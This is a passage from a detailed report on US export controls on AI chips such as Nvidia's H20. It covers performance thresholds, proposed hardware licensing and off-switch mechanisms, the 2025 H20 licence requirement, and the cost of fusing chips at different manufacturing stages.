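They found that combining theoretical compute with limits on a chip's architecture, such as the size or speed of particular parts, could make that range up to 42.4 times narrower than limiting compute alone. This was the best result among the measures they tested, not a typical one, but it suggests that a regulator could limit AI performance much more precisely and leave more freedom for chips meant for other work.

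Ning and Wentzlaff call this an "architecture-first" approach and apply it to gaming cards. The October 2023 rule distinguishes gaming cards from data-centre chips partly by how the maker markets them, which is why the RTX 4090D and L20 had such different limits despite using the same die. They propose describing an architecture that works well for games but is inherently slow at AI, so that the same technical limits could apply to every chip, however its maker advertises it.

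A later Princeton study, which Wentzlaff co-wrote, indicates which parts such a rule might limit. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 running matrix multiplications typical of prefill and decode. Reducing its L2 cache to an eighth lowered prefill performance by 71% to 80%, depending on how they made the cut, but hardly changed decode performance. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold lowered decode performance by 80% and barely affected prefill. Slowing the main memory's clock to an eighth of its speed lowered decode performance by 68%.

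A regulator could therefore target either phase. But the results come from deep cuts to one chip design, and engineers might change their software or rearrange the hardware to compensate. Adding limits also gives designers more thresholds to optimise around. Makers might respond to a cap on cache size, for example, by enlarging the memory inside each core, unless the rule covered that too.

### Did the limits slow training?

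Gupta and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that performance thresholds are futile because better software can make up for weaker hardware. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched or exceeded other leading open models on several tests, and Tencent states in its documentation that it used the H20 for training.

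Gupta and colleagues also looked for evidence in Tencent's published code. It uses a communication library that works only on Nvidia GPUs, and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. It also moves data directly between GPUs over InfiniBand, a feature Nvidia supports only on data-centre chips. These clues rule out many GPUs but cannot distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the claim depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had little obvious reason to hide any use of other chips, since papers on some of its other models mention A100s and H100s.

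To reduce the work, Tencent made Hunyuan-Large a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3. It also spread the work out by dividing the parameters and other training data among many GPUs. The H20's 96 GB of memory helped because a GPU with more memory can hold a larger share of the model and needs to exchange less data with the others. Gupta and colleagues argue that plentiful memory can be worth more than fast cores, and that Chinese buyers may have had an advantage over American ones in this respect.

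They understate how much slower the H20 is, though. They put its performance at three-quarters of the H100's, close to the 71% that Mujtaba reports from the Geekbench test. That test mainly uses the general arithmetic units, which Nvidia cut far less than the Tensor Cores. Training relies on matrix multiplication, for which the H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak performance.

DeepSeek-V3 gives an idea of what this means for a large training run. The main phase took about 3.7 trillion trillion operations, and 2,048 H800s completed it in about 54 days. The same number of H20s running at their theoretical 8-bit maximum the whole time would need:

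3.7 trillion trillion ÷ (2,048 × 296 trillion) ≈ 6.1 million seconds ≈ 71 days

No real training run comes close to that maximum. If the H20s used the same share of their peak as DeepSeek's H800s did, they would need about 360 days. The true figure would be in between, because an H20 has faster memory and links relative to its compute and would spend less time waiting for data.

A company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Matching one H100's peak performance takes 6.7 H20s, which would cost about $80,000 at the $12,000 each that Mujtaba reports. They would also draw nearly four times as much power as the H100, and a larger cluster is harder to keep running without failures.

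The software methods that Tencent used do not close this gap by themselves, because American companies can use them on faster chips. Whether the limits worked depends on their goal. Chinese companies still trained capable models, including Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek used chips it could buy before the 2023 rule. But according to Export Compliance Daily, Raimondo had described the goal as significantly slowing China's development of frontier AI. A sevenfold difference in compute per chip could do that even if software improves equally fast in both countries.

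The difference also grew as newer chips came out, since the thresholds stayed the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rules held freely exportable Nvidia GPUs to a level that Nvidia had passed in 2020. They estimate that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips had reached 23.6-fold before the government changed its policy. IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes that even the older H100 and H200 exceed the TPP threshold almost tenfold. That figure applies to the lowest threshold, 1,600, but both chips have 3.3 times the upper threshold of 4,800.

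*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. The gap in total compute would be larger, because American companies can buy faster chips. But the gap also depends on how much each country's companies invest and how many chips China can make, so these estimates do not show how much of it the performance limits caused.

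The limits affect some stages of training more than others. Initial training on large amounts of text depends heavily on matrix arithmetic, where the H20 is weakest. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers, and the training favours those that score well. Writing the answers is decode, so an H20 can do much of that work almost as fast as an H100, or faster.

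## Proposals for limits that a licence can change, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia has not announced any way for owners to change the H20's limits after a sale. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its October 2023 thresholds, it also asked for technical ways to keep fast chips out of large training runs, and said it would consider exempting chips with such features from ECCN 3A090. Several of the designs that followed leave the chip's hardware intact and use a cryptographically signed permission to set how much of it the owner may use.

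### The request for technical solutions

In an example BIS gave, a maker would sell AI chips, host processors and network cards together as one set. Up to perhaps 256 AI chips in the set could exchange data at full speed, but traffic with anything outside the set could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A tamper-proof circuit in each device would hold the private key.

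The aim was to permit training "at a small or medium scale", but 256 fast chips can do a lot of it. DeepSeek needed about 54 days for the main phase of training V3 on 2,048 H800s. At the same speed per chip, 256 of them would need about 432 days. Using one set would therefore slow such a project eightfold but not prevent it, and the limit would also depend on stopping the owner from combining sets.

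The limit of 1 gigabyte per second would make that very slow with ordinary methods. Suppose each set trains its own copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and the sets exchange results after every step:

671 billion parameters × 2 bytes ≈ 1,340 gigabytes

Sending this much data would take at least 22 minutes. In a normal cluster, 256 network cards, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second, could send it in about a tenth of a second. A training step usually takes seconds, so the sets would spend nearly all their time waiting.

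BIS asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand.

### Fixed Set

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed two mechanisms called Fixed Set and Offline Licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both and discusses how an attacker might defeat them.

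Fixed Set closely follows BIS's example:

1. The maker assembles a group of chips, or pod, and authorises each chip to use fast links only with the others in its pod.
2. A root of trust, a small protected circuit that vouches for the rest of the chip, confirms the identity of each partner.
3. Data going to or from any other device has to use a slow connection.
4. The chips look for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find one.

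A pod's membership is meant to stay fixed, but O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version in which each chip checks its partners' identities and blocks communication with more than a certain number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number with a signed message, which makes this a licensed limit on links.

Both versions have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner must be able to replace one without gaining a way to add more. A chip or network card also has information only about its immediate neighbours, not the layout of the whole cluster. One solution would be to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and give decryption keys only to the permitted number of partners. The H100 has encryption circuits for its PCIe connection, but NVLink would probably need its own.

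An attacker might need to unlock only a few chips in a cluster. When pods train copies of the same model, they only need to exchange averaged results, and the unlocked chips could carry those between pods. The effort needed for an attack would then hardly grow with the size of the cluster.

### Offline Licensing

Offline Licensing limits how much a chip can compute, however its owner connects it. The regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of work, and the owner can deliver it by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally until the meter reaches zero. It then slows down or stops until it receives another licence. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that RAND's version cuts the chip to 1% of its performance.

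At 1%, an H100 would have a TPP of about 158, far below the lowest threshold of 1,600. A regulator could choose a milder fallback, such as 15%, which would give a TPP of about 2,375, almost the same as the H20's. The chip could then run like an H20 until a licence restored its H100 performance. BIS would probably need to write an exemption for such a chip, because TPP is based on the maximum theoretical speed, which a licence could fully restore.

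O'Gara and colleagues list quantities that a chip could meter, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy, memory traffic and traffic over its links. The chip could also slow only one of these when the allowance runs out. A regulator could then limit decode by restricting memory traffic, which the 2023 thresholds do not cover, without asking the maker for a new product. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and link traffic. But those counters are for debugging and firmware can access them, so they would be a weak basis for a limit that the owner wants to evade.

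### Licensing through a firmware update

The quickest way to introduce licences would be to use security features that chips already have. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version. The example licence contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles. At the H100's 1.83 billion cycles per second, it would last:

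10^15 ÷ 1.83 billion ≈ 546,000 seconds ≈ 6.3 days

The chip would use it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the maker signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity number and a serial number higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
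4. It counts down clock cycles and halts at zero unless it finds another licence.

Turning the chip off erases any unused part of the current licence. Saving the unused part would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

The chip could record used licences in spare eFuses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the 100 to cover five years. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the regulator to sign. An old reply would not work because it would contain the wrong number.

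Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a robust version in six, and could start using it within a year. The job looked simpler than building Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, since the firmware would not have to recognise a particular kind of work. The chip would need signed firmware, protection against reverting to older firmware, and permanent memory that is hard to alter. One version of the H100 appears to have all three, based on Nvidia's documentation.

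The mining limiter shows another risk, because Nvidia itself released a driver without it. Under Petrie's scheme, one flawed signed firmware release would remove the limit from every chip that could still load it. Physical attacks are another weakness. Petrie and Aarne explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a voltage attack during the signature check can make the chip accept unsigned code. Petrie suggested in a 2024 paper that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Kate's 2026 attack on the CMP 170HX was slow but needed only cheap parts, though the H100 may be better protected than that card.

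Chips already sold would also need the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. Neither incentive would matter much to someone who bought smuggled chips and expects no support from Nvidia.

### A security module on every chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a more permanent arrangement in which every high-performance data-centre AI chip has a hardened security module. The module blocks the chip from operating unless it has up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require it, a current licence for that individual chip.

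Compulsory firmware updates would let the maker fix security flaws in chips it has already sold. They would also let a regulator apply new export rules to those chips by changing what the firmware enforces.

CNAS recommends introducing the system in stages. Licences in firmware would come first, as an extra precaution for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. Next would come hardware that reveals tampering, which is useful where inspectors can visit. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary functions, but their makers did not generally design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to close this gap.

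### Off-switches spread across the die

A single module gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the die. Each controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or a switch that routes data to the left or right. Every block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on:

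1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the regulator.
2. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops performing its function.

A chip with some of its additions or data routes missing produces wrong results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The regulator's public key is part of the wiring, so changing the chip's fuses, as Kate did, would not replace it. Reading the key would not help an attacker either, because it is not secret.

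The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, this comes to:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip's transistors

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors tight, because experience with smartcards shows that protecting against voltage attacks and information leaks through power use requires extra circuitry. But even blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5% of an H100. Fitting thousands of them into the layout may be harder than finding the space, and a design flaw in the blocks could shut down chips whose owners have valid licences.

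The blocks' random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which could worry operators who keep their systems offline to prevent leaks. Petrie puts the total at about 10 kilobytes per chip.

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip to avoid relying on one method. Some would use cryptography that quantum computers are less likely to break. Others would replace the random number with a counter stored in antifuses. At one bit per licence, 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

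### Fuses that disable a chip after tampering

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce rules and stop the AI chip if the owner did not install regular updates, for example every three months.

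If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys inside. It can also blow many tiny fuses on the AI chip, which makes the chip permanently useless. Unlike the fuses used in binning, these stay intact unless somebody tries to remove the limit. The detection circuit works independently of the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

According to Petrie and Aarne, evidence of tampering is enough if the parties only want to verify how someone has used a chip, because anyone who cheats risks being caught. But if an owner might break the rules openly, the chip has to disable itself before the owner can remove the limit. Export limits on China probably fall into the second case, since American inspectors cannot count on access to Chinese data centres.

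False alarms would be expensive. If each chip had one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. The enclosure must also let heat out, and it makes repairs harder.

### How the three kinds of limit compare

| | Fixed limit | Firmware limit | Licensed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Meant to be permanent | New firmware can change it | A new licence can change it |
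| Stricter rule | Does not affect chips already sold | Owners must install an update | Chips slow down when current licences run out |
| Looser rule | Chips already sold stay slow | An update can restore speed | A new licence can restore speed |
| Who must be trusted | The maker, until sale | The maker, for as long as it signs firmware | The maker and everyone who controls a signing key |
| Resistance to tampering | Best record so far, with one serious failure on the CMP 170HX | Poor record | Unproven on AI chips |
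| Readiness | In use | In use | Possibly a year in firmware, several years in dedicated hardware |

Licensed limits would have made the biggest difference when the rules changed. The October 2023 rule stopped new sales of the A800 and H800 but did not affect the thousands already in China. With licensed limits, the US government could have slowed those chips. Buyers would have known this in advance and might have been less willing to buy.

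### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how far the published work on them had progressed by April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" that only engineering work remains. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, while "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The ratings most relevant to export limits are:

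| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licence checks using existing security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that can resist a state | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Sealed enclosure with guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
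| Joint control by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari based these ratings on a review of the literature, not on tests, and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari gave links a low rating even though BIS had used that approach as its example.

CNAS estimates that developing a secure mechanism would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate of a further four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, which brings the total to between five and a half and eight years. If chipmakers had begun in January 2024, when CNAS published its proposal, the process would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032.

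Petrie and Aarne use a different method and estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the older generation irrelevant to frontier AI. They base the second figure on how quickly Nvidia's installed computing power has grown. Replacement would probably take longer in a country that cannot freely buy new chips, because its companies have more reason to keep old ones running.

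Components that a data centre adds to existing chips would be faster to introduce. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card with a secure version that checks all traffic. But an attacker could separate an added component from the chip more easily than a circuit on the die.

### Making exports depend on security features

Nvidia has little reason to spend years on a feature that lets a regulator slow its products, unless it can sell more chips as a result. CNAS therefore recommended that the Commerce Department promise better access to export markets in return for specific security features. This could include easier licences for lower-risk customers in China. In December, CNAS (2024) also proposed exempting chips with an agreed set of features from new restrictions.

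Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives a more detailed plan, which would change an exception in BIS's rule of January 2025. The exception let companies in many countries each receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would reduce this to about 200 for countries where smuggling is a concern, but keep the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn one, a chip maker would have to show that it can detect when a chip has moved to a forbidden country, that the chip can be slowed there, or both. The protection would have to be costly to remove, preferably with a cost that rises with the number of chips.

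The plan lets the maker choose the method, because BIS lacks the staff to write detailed specifications for technology that does not exist yet. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Cloud providers then built and advertised services that met the standard.

The January 2025 exception lost its importance when BIS announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The principle could still apply to other quotas or licences. But Burga would not use certified chips to relax controls on China or Russia, because a determined state might remove the protection. Under this approach, licensed limits would not replace products like the H20, which Nvidia made for China. Burga is more cautious than BIS's original request, which raised the possibility of exempting such chips from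 ECCN 3A090 altogether.

### Training over slow links

Fixed Set assumes that large training runs need fast links between all their chips. Researchers have been weakening this assumption with methods that let groups of chips train separately and exchange results only occasionally. Ansari cites work showing that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the groups exchanged results every 38 minutes.

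At 16 bits per parameter, 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes. Under BIS's suggested limit of 1 gigabyte per second, transferring them would take 20 seconds, a negligible delay in a 38-minute cycle. Transferring a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take at least 22 minutes, which is still shorter than the cycle, and the chips could continue calculating during the transfer. Engineers could also compress the data. The limit looked prohibitive for ordinary training, but it might therefore be tolerable with these methods.

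It is less clear that they work as well for the largest models. Exchanging results less often can make training less efficient. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. A regulator could choose a lower limit or smaller sets, but either would make the product less useful to honest customers.

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that decentralised training would mainly undermine limits on clusters and would affect licensing much less. A chip with an expired licence is slow wherever the other chips it works with are located. Decentralised training is therefore less of a problem for Offline Licensing than for Fixed Set, but Offline Licensing gives the licensing authority far more power over the chip's owner.

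### The dispute over back doors

That power became a diplomatic issue in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. It cited calls by American politicians for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied having one.

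On 5 August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a broader rejection on the company's blog. He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that any built-in remote control would be a permanent weakness that criminals or hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to keep copies of the keys so it could decrypt messages, but researchers found serious flaws in the system. Reber accepted features such as remote locking for lost phones, because the owner chooses to use them.

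CNAS had addressed part of this objection in January 2024 by arguing that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. An offline licence does not require anyone to connect to the chip. The owner requests the licence, and the regulator learns which chip it is for but not what the chip is calculating. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be public so that buyers can inspect it for hidden functions.

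Reber's concern about security is harder to dismiss. Someone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could eventually disable all the chips that depend on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places, using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence. These measures would reduce the damage from a single theft or mistake, but they would not help if a government decided to stop issuing licences.

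The main problem for a foreign buyer may be that even an openly documented off-switch, which is not a back door, lets another country turn off the buyer's data centre. Ansari argues that engineering alone cannot remove this objection, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often a model for AI treaties, cannot shut down a country's nuclear facilities remotely. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip could be used in certain ways. This might suit a treaty, but it suits export controls badly because the United States is unlikely to give China a vote on the speed limits for Chinese companies' chips.

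A compromise would be to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules for their design. An export chip could be an H100 that can always run at 15% of its full speed and needs a licence only to run faster. A Chinese buyer could then lose the extra speed but would always have the computing power of an H20. The US government would give up the ability to completely disable smuggled chips, which is one of the main reasons for proposing licences.

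## The H20 restriction of 2025 and the cost of fixing a chip to one rule

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for selling the H20 to China, although neither the chip nor the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 had changed. The new requirement was based on the speed of the chip's memory and links, which Nvidia had not reduced because the October 2023 rule did not limit it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The US government allowed some sales again that summer, but China's government then restricted them, and Nvidia sold very few H20s.

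### The supercomputer argument

A chip below the thresholds can still need a licence if the seller has reason to believe that the buyer will use it in a supercomputer in China. US rules define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet.

Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the new requirement, IFP argued that Chinese companies were probably using H20s in supercomputers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips for more than $16 billion. IFP calculated that a site with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer. To stay below that limit, the three companies would have needed around 500 data centres, and they had good reason to build fewer, larger ones.

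IFP's limit implies that each chip counts for:

200,000 teraflops ÷ 2,700 ≈ 74 teraflops

That is half the H20's 16-bit speed and matches the speed of its Tensor Cores in a shortened 32-bit format. If only the general arithmetic units count, at 44 teraflops per chip, a site could hold about 4,500 chips, and the order would still fill almost 300 sites. The 64-bit limit hardly mattered, because Nvidia had cut the H20 to 1 teraflop at 64 bits, so a buyer would have needed 100,000 chips to reach the limit.

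IFP's evidence of a past breach was weaker. It calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train Hunyuan-Large on a cluster below the limit, and concluded that the company had probably used a larger one. But IFP also said DeepSeek-V3 took four months to train, so a run of that length would not have been unusual. The definition also depends on how tightly an operator packs its servers, which outsiders could not see.

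IFP wanted BIS to stop the shipments immediately and then close the gap in its thresholds. BIS could add a limit on memory bandwidth or control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM. It already required a licence for HBM on its own, but not for a chip like the H20 that included it.

### The licence requirement

On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies headquartered in any of them. The requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) said in a filing on 15 April that the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP later wrote that the government had found H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia's filing mentions only a risk.

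The requirement sets no threshold of its own, so the H20's specifications of 4.0 terabytes per second for memory and 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink became the limit. It is unclear how a chipmaker should judge a "combination" of the two. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department was also restricting AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

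Nvidia first forecast charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a final figure of $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the charge was lower because the company could reuse some materials (*NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth before the quarter ended, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

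The charge was large partly because Nvidia has to order so far ahead that it can lose money on chips that have not yet been made. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* says that manufacturing some products has taken more than twelve months and that the company may order components without being able to cancel.

### Why Nvidia could not turn H20s into something else

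In May 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of the H20 with much less memory. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seemed to rule this out, telling investors, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." Hopper is Nvidia's name for the H100's generation. He probably meant that no version would have satisfied both the government and the customers, since Nvidia could presumably have disabled more of the chip's memory controllers and links. The H20 already had only 15% of the H100's matrix performance. Customers bought it mainly for its advantage in decode, which slower memory would have removed.

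To sell the H20s elsewhere at a higher grade, as H100s, Nvidia would have had to enable another 54 SMs and run the Tensor Cores about four times as fast. If fuses enforce these limits, the company has no practical way to do that without a flaw like the GA100's, because a blown fuse cannot be restored.

Nvidia has not disclosed whether it uses fuses to limit the H20, but the charge is indirect evidence that it does. If firmware alone had limited the chips, Nvidia could have signed new firmware to remove the limits and sold the chips at a much higher price. Huang instead said the company could neither sell nor repurpose the stock. The evidence isn't conclusive, because demand for the H100 was also falling. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips already brought in nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue that quarter.

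Kress said in May that the H20 had no market outside China, but Fortune (2025) reported that sales of H20 stock elsewhere brought Nvidia a $180 million benefit in the following quarter. Still, most buyers outside China had little reason to want a chip with so little compute, because they could choose from Nvidia's full range.

The H20's permanent limits made it acceptable for export but also hard to sell to anyone else. A maker cannot easily avoid this problem by keeping a secret way to restore fused chips. Smugglers and foreign buyers would want the same method, and one leak could undo the limit on every chip already sold.

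### Permission to sell

In August 2025 the US government began licensing some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. Nvidia earned about $60 million from these, just over 1% of its H20 revenue in the first weeks of the quarter that ended in April 2025. Nvidia (2026) attributes the low sales to restrictions by the Chinese government, which encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips and had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained back doors.

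Nvidia offered Chinese customers reduced chips to comply with US export controls, but doing so also created a legal problem for it in China. On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated unfairly against these customers by offering them degraded products. They argued that this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

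Chinese technical standards could make it even harder to design a chip that complies with US export rules. Nvidia reports that a Chinese agency has endorsed standards for data centres based on a chip's compute per watt and compute relative to memory bandwidth. The H20 would do badly on both because Nvidia cut its compute but kept its memory fast. A chip with more compute would come closer to meeting the Chinese standards but might exceed the US limit on TPP.

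A chip without special limits can also lose its market. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year, after China restricted sales of that chip. The charge was less than a tenth of the one for the H20, probably because the H200 is also sold in other countries, though Nvidia may just have had less stock. In November 2026 the company's sales forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

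### When to set the limit

A maker that expects the rules to change has a reason to limit a chip as late as possible. The table compares the four points at which it can do so. The times are rough because makers do not publish them for each stage.

| | Time from setting the limit to sale | Stock at risk if the rule changes | Working silicon lost | Risk that a buyer reverses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
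| Design | Years | Everything made with the new masks | None, because the extra circuits do not exist | None |
| Wafer test | Months | All dies tested but not yet sold | Working cores on every limited die | Low with fuses |
| Packaging | Weeks to months | All packaged chips | Memory controllers or links with nothing attached | Low inside the package, higher on the board |
| Final test | Days to weeks | Finished chips only | Working cores, as at wafer test | Low with fuses, higher with firmware |

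Building the limit into the chip's design protects best against tampering, but the rules have changed too quickly for this approach. The October 2023 rules came twelve months after those of October 2022, and the H20 requirement followed eighteen months later. A maker that started designing a new die for the 2022 rules could easily have finished it after the 2023 rules replaced them. The A800, which reused an existing die, was in production within weeks.

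At wafer test, the maker learns which cores are faulty, so it can reserve the worst dies for the restricted product. If it uses electrical fuses instead of laser links, it can store the test results for each die and blow the fuses later.

Some choices have to be made before final test. The packaging company must decide how many HBM stacks to mount, and the H20 seems to have one more stack than the H100. A fuse could later disable a stack's memory controllers, but the maker would already have paid for the memory.

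Waiting also makes firmware limits more tempting, because they would let the maker reassign even finished chips until they ship. But buyers would then receive chips with all their cores intact, restricted by a type of limit that people have often defeated.

### An example with 100,000 dies

Suppose that a maker has 100,000 working dies for a restricted product that sells in only one country. A new rule closes that market overnight. The following figures are assumptions, not any company's real costs:

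- 60,000 dies are waiting for packaging, 20,000 are in packages but have not had their final test, and 20,000 are finished and unsold.
- A tested die costs $400. Memory and packaging add $2,600.
- The same package also suits a full-speed product, which sells elsewhere for $25,000.
- A tenth of the dies have too many faults to become the full-speed product.

If the maker blew the fuses at wafer test, all 100,000 dies have lost their market. If it was going to blow them at final test, it loses the 20,000 finished chips and the faulty tenth of the other 80,000:

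20,000 + 8,000 = 28,000 dies

| Where the maker sets the limit | Dies with no market | Money already spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | 100,000 | $144 million |
| Packaging | 46,000 | $122 million |
| Final test | 28,000 | $68 million |

A limit built into the design would cause at least as large a loss as one set at wafer test, because the wafers still in the factory would lose their market too. Setting the limit at packaging instead of wafer test saves more than half the dies but little money, because dies awaiting packaging have cost only $400 each. Most of the expense comes later, from the memory and the package.

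The maker may lose much more in sales than in costs. If it waits until final test to limit the dies, it can still sell 72,000 dies as the full-speed product for $1.8 billion, after spending another $140 million on packaging. If it had limited them earlier, the sales it lost would depend on its spare capacity. A maker with plenty could replace the dies within months and lose mainly their cost. IFP argued that Nvidia lacked spare capacity in 2025, with several buyers for every chip it could make, and that each H20 took up capacity for a faster chip.

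A lower TPP limit would have a different effect. Suppose the limit fell from 2,400 to 2,000 and the restricted product, like the H20, had 78 SMs and a TPP of 2,368. The maker could disable 13 more SMs, which would bring TPP down to about 1,970. It could do this by blowing additional fuses, even on dies it had already limited at wafer test, though finished chips would have to go back to a tester. All the dies could still be sold unless customers refused the slower chip.

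If the limit rises instead, configuring the dies early is again a disadvantage, because fuses can lower a die's speed but not raise it. All 100,000 dies would stay at 2,368, while a maker that had waited could give the 80,000 unfinished ones the higher speed.

Nvidia has not disclosed when it sets the H20's limits or how much of its stock was finished, so it is unclear how much it could have saved by setting them later. The charge was $1 billion below the forecast, and Kress attributed the difference to reused materials, which gives some idea of how much Nvidia could still recover after the rule changed.

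### Why the place of packaging matters

Under export rules, delaying the limit restricts where a maker can package and test its chips. Until the maker blows the fuses, an H20 die is an H100 die, with a TPP of about 15,800 when 132 of its SMs are enabled, so it needs a licence to go to China even if the finished product would not. A maker that sets the limit at wafer test in Taiwan could in principle send the dies to China for packaging, but one that waits until final test has to keep packaging and testing in countries where it can legally send the full-speed chip.

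Dies that have not yet been limited are also more valuable to a smuggler. In the example, a maker that waits until final test to blow the fuses has 80,000 of these dies in warehouses and packaging plants, each with nearly seven times the TPP of the finished product. Blowing the fuses at wafer test would mean that no unrestricted dies reached those sites.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

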